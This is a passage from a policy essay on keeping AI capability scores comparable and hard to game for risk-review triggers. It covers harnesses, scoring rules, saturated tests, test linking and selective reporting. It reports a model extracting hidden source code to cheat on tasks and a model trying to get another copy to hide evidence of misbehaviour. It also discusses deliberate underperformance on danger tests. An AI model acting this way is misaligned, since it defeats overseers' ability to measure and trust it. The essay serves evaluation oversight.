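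METR separately assessed the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

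This doesn't prove Anthropic was wrong in April. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, so human researchers may have produced the first jump and AI much of the later progress. But readers can't check either account properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster.

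That is a fair reason to withhold the causes of an acceleration, but not its size. A developer could publish its index scores, including those of unreleased models, and promise a review whenever the slope ratio exceeds a stated value, whatever the cause. Outsiders could then check that the review took place, and the reviewers could examine the cause in private.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the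 filing is about where the company's research is heading. If Anthropic had relied only on model-by-model review, it would not yet have reported meeting the threshold.

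## Keeping scores comparable and hard to game

A change trigger only works if the difference between two scores comes from the models. Part of the difference often comes from how testers ran the test, marked the answers or calculated the result. A model can also improve while its score stays the same, because the test has no harder tasks left.

### Harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's organisers published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from a standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and the higher score comes from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to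 "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the standard one.

OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with similar settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

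Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that it had made the same mistaken comparison itself. In the standard harness, Astra's lead was about 55 points, not 92.

A developer can detect a harness effect by rerunning the reference model in the new harness. Suppose model A scored 20 on moving through a network in the old harness, and model B scored 45 in the new one. If A scores 40 in the new harness, B's real gain over A is 5 points, not 25.

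Subtracting a fixed bonus from B's score wouldn't work, because a harness can help one model more than another. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran the same tasks in two systems, Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Some of the difference was chance, but GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria.

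The rerun shows that B has barely improved, but also that A is more capable than its reviewers thought. An attacker could use the new harness with A too, so the developer should reopen A's review.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them clearly. A developer could do the same, using a plain, fixed harness for the long-term series and the strongest available harness to estimate what an attacker could achieve. It should tune the stronger harness on separate tasks, as METR does, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the evaluation scores.

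### Scoring rules and corrections

METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
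| No attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Ignoring the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

When reasonable scoring rules disagree this much, the score is too unreliable to use as a trigger. The developer should choose a rule before it sees the results, apply it to both models and repair the tasks that allowed cheating. Counting cheating as failure can also make a cyber index miss a hacking skill, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown one. Reviewers should see every such case, even if the index falls.

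Many tests use an AI model to mark answers, and a new marker can change the scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the markers for three tests in its general capability index and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than half the change a 5-point trigger requires. A developer that keeps its models' answers can have the new marker grade the old answers without running the models again.

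Calculation errors are simple to correct if the developer has kept the raw results. In March 2026, METR fixed an error that had made its curves of success against task length too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Readers can recognize such a correction because old scores change on one date without any new runs.

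Mistakes in the questions can go unnoticed for longer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems, and Epoch AI first estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch finally corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the set in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

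Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A change trigger would still give a false alarm if it compared a new model's corrected score with an old model's uncorrected one. Developers should suspect an error in any question that every strong model fails, especially if the models give the same "wrong" answer.

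### Tests with nothing left to measure

An index can miss capability gains once one of its tests is saturated. The blogger Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 78.5% and 30.3%. Astra's successor cannot score higher on ExploitBench, so if the two tests count equally towards one component, it will have to gain 10 points on ExploitGym to raise the component by 5.

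A developer can calculate when a trigger will stop working:

Highest usable reference score = test's ceiling − rise that triggers a review

On a 100-point scale, a 20-point override can trigger only if the reference model scores 80 or less. If the reference model scores 85, no successor can gain 20 points, however dangerous it is. ExploitGym's practical ceiling is about 65%, so the limit there is a raw score of about 45%, and Astra is already close to it.

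Scores become unreliable before they reach the maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

Near the top of the range, a better performance can produce a lower score. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not, the result fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

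The signs of saturation are several models tied near the maximum, wide error margins, and a component that stays level while harder tests of the same skill show improvement. The developer needs a harder test before the reference model passes the limit. Until it has one, it should treat the skill as untested and review every new model. The harder test may also saturate soon. METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the expanded set nearly saturated.

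### Linking an old test to a new one

Replacing a test also changes the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 and 51 in September on an updated version that added harder tests and dropped a saturated one.

The remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models. Suppose model B has passed a full review and become the reference, and the developer then introduces a harder network test. The next model, C, scores 45% on it. B's score on file is also 45%, so C appears not to have improved. The developer then runs A and B on the new test:

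| Model | Old test | New test | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8.5% | −1.39 | −2.38 | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | 23% | −0.20 | −1.21 | 1.01 |
| C | Not run | 45% | – | −0.20 | – |

The new test is about 1.0 log-odds harder for both A and B. Adding 1.0 to C's log-odds of −0.20 gives 0.80, which corresponds to 69% on the old test. C therefore scores about 24 points higher than B on the old scale, enough to trigger the 20-point override.

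The developer could decide whether to review C by comparing its 45% on the new test with B's 23%. It needs the link to continue a trend line or to keep using a threshold that experts set on the old scale. The link also depends on the differences for A and B being similar. If they were 0.3 for A and 1.7 for B, the tests might be measuring different skills. The developer should then run more models on both tests, and start a new series if the differences are still dissimilar.

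METR had this problem when it expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes on the new set, which is 2.3 times GPT-5's old result but only 1.5 times GPT-5's new one.

METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series because running those models on the new set would have required significant changes to the harness. Joining estimates this way is acceptable for a long trend but too imprecise for triggering a review. Some other models were no longer publicly available, which is a further reason for a developer to keep its reference models usable.

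### Incentives to distort the score

A high score helps a company sell a model, but a low score on a danger index can help it avoid a review. ARC Prize published twelve results for Astra, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. A company with results like these could advertise the highest and put the lowest in its risk report. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which setting shows a model's full ability, because more reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with low effort and 35.2% with none.

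An unexplained change of settings is a reason for suspicion, and so is a single score when the developer must have run several tests. To prevent selective reporting, the developer should register the settings and number of runs in advance, keep them the same for both models, and publish every result.

Companies can also train a model towards the tests, sometimes inadvertently. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 scored, and that the task topics were public. Extra training on those topics could raise a model's time horizon without making it much better at other work. With a danger index, a company might do the reverse and train its model to fail the listed tasks while leaving similar skills intact.

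Comparing scores on public and private tasks can reveal either practice. When METR excluded its public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is especially good at the optimisation problems among them. A gap like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove gaming.

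The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a model deliberately underperforms, its index will be too low. Possible signs include much better results in daily use than in tests, failure on easy tasks despite success on hard ones, and reasoning that mentions the evaluation.

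None of these signs is conclusive, and their absence isn't very reassuring. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less visible misbehavior, because the models may have learned to evade detection. Checking whether they have requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A developer should therefore let staff who see a surprising ability in daily use request a review, regardless of the index score.

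### Secret tests and public scrutiny

Private tests are harder to train towards. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled their weight in its index to 40% in early September, then raised it to 45% in its next update. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and Epoch AI's first estimate of the error rate was much too low.

A private test may not be secret from the companies whose models it is used to evaluate. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

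Outside testers can check some of what the public can't, but the company may control what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Globaia reports that after a later investigation at Anthropic, METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

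I think the best compromise is to keep the current tasks secret and publish almost everything else, including what each test measures, how many tasks it has, the weights, the harness, the scoring rule and the component scores. The developer can release old tasks when it replaces them, unless they would help an attacker. The developer's contract with outside testers should let them report, without its approval, whether the trigger fired and whether a review followed.

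### A maintenance routine

The intervals below are suggestions for a developer that releases about four models a year.

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| For each new model | Runs it and the reference model under the same conditions |
| Every three months | Reruns the reference model in the strongest current harness and checks for saturated tests |
| When a test, harness or scoring rule changes | Runs the old and new versions on several models and records the change |
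| Before a new formula or trigger takes effect | Tests it on past models |
| Every six months | Renews the weights and triggers, or lets them lapse |

The change log should state what changed, when and why, with the reference model's score before and after. Artificial Analysis keeps a good public log, which covers nine versions of its index between January and November 2026 and lists changes to tests, weights and markers. Anyone who copies a score should also copy its index version. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka records the date of his data and checks the index version before updating a score.

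Artificial Analysis held back updates during major model launches to keep its index stable. A developer should likewise make any changes to its risk index before a new model's results arrive.

Back-testing shows which past decisions a new rule would have changed. Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol on the 4 September version of the Artificial Analysis index and 6 points higher on the next version. A 5-point trigger would have required a review only on the later version, although neither model had changed. A developer that finds a reversal like this should explain it before adopting the new version. A few past models can't show which rule is more accurate, and a rule designed to fit them perfectly may fail on the next model.

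Weights and triggers need an expiry date because people tend to keep using a number after the reasons for it no longer apply. The EPA kept its cut-off of 28.50 after it rewrote the formula behind the score. To renew a trigger, a named person should confirm that no component is too close to its ceiling, that the weights still reflect how attacks work, and that the back-tests are up to date. If nobody confirms this by the deadline, every new model should get a full review until someone does. Otherwise, a company could escape reviews by letting the trigger expire.
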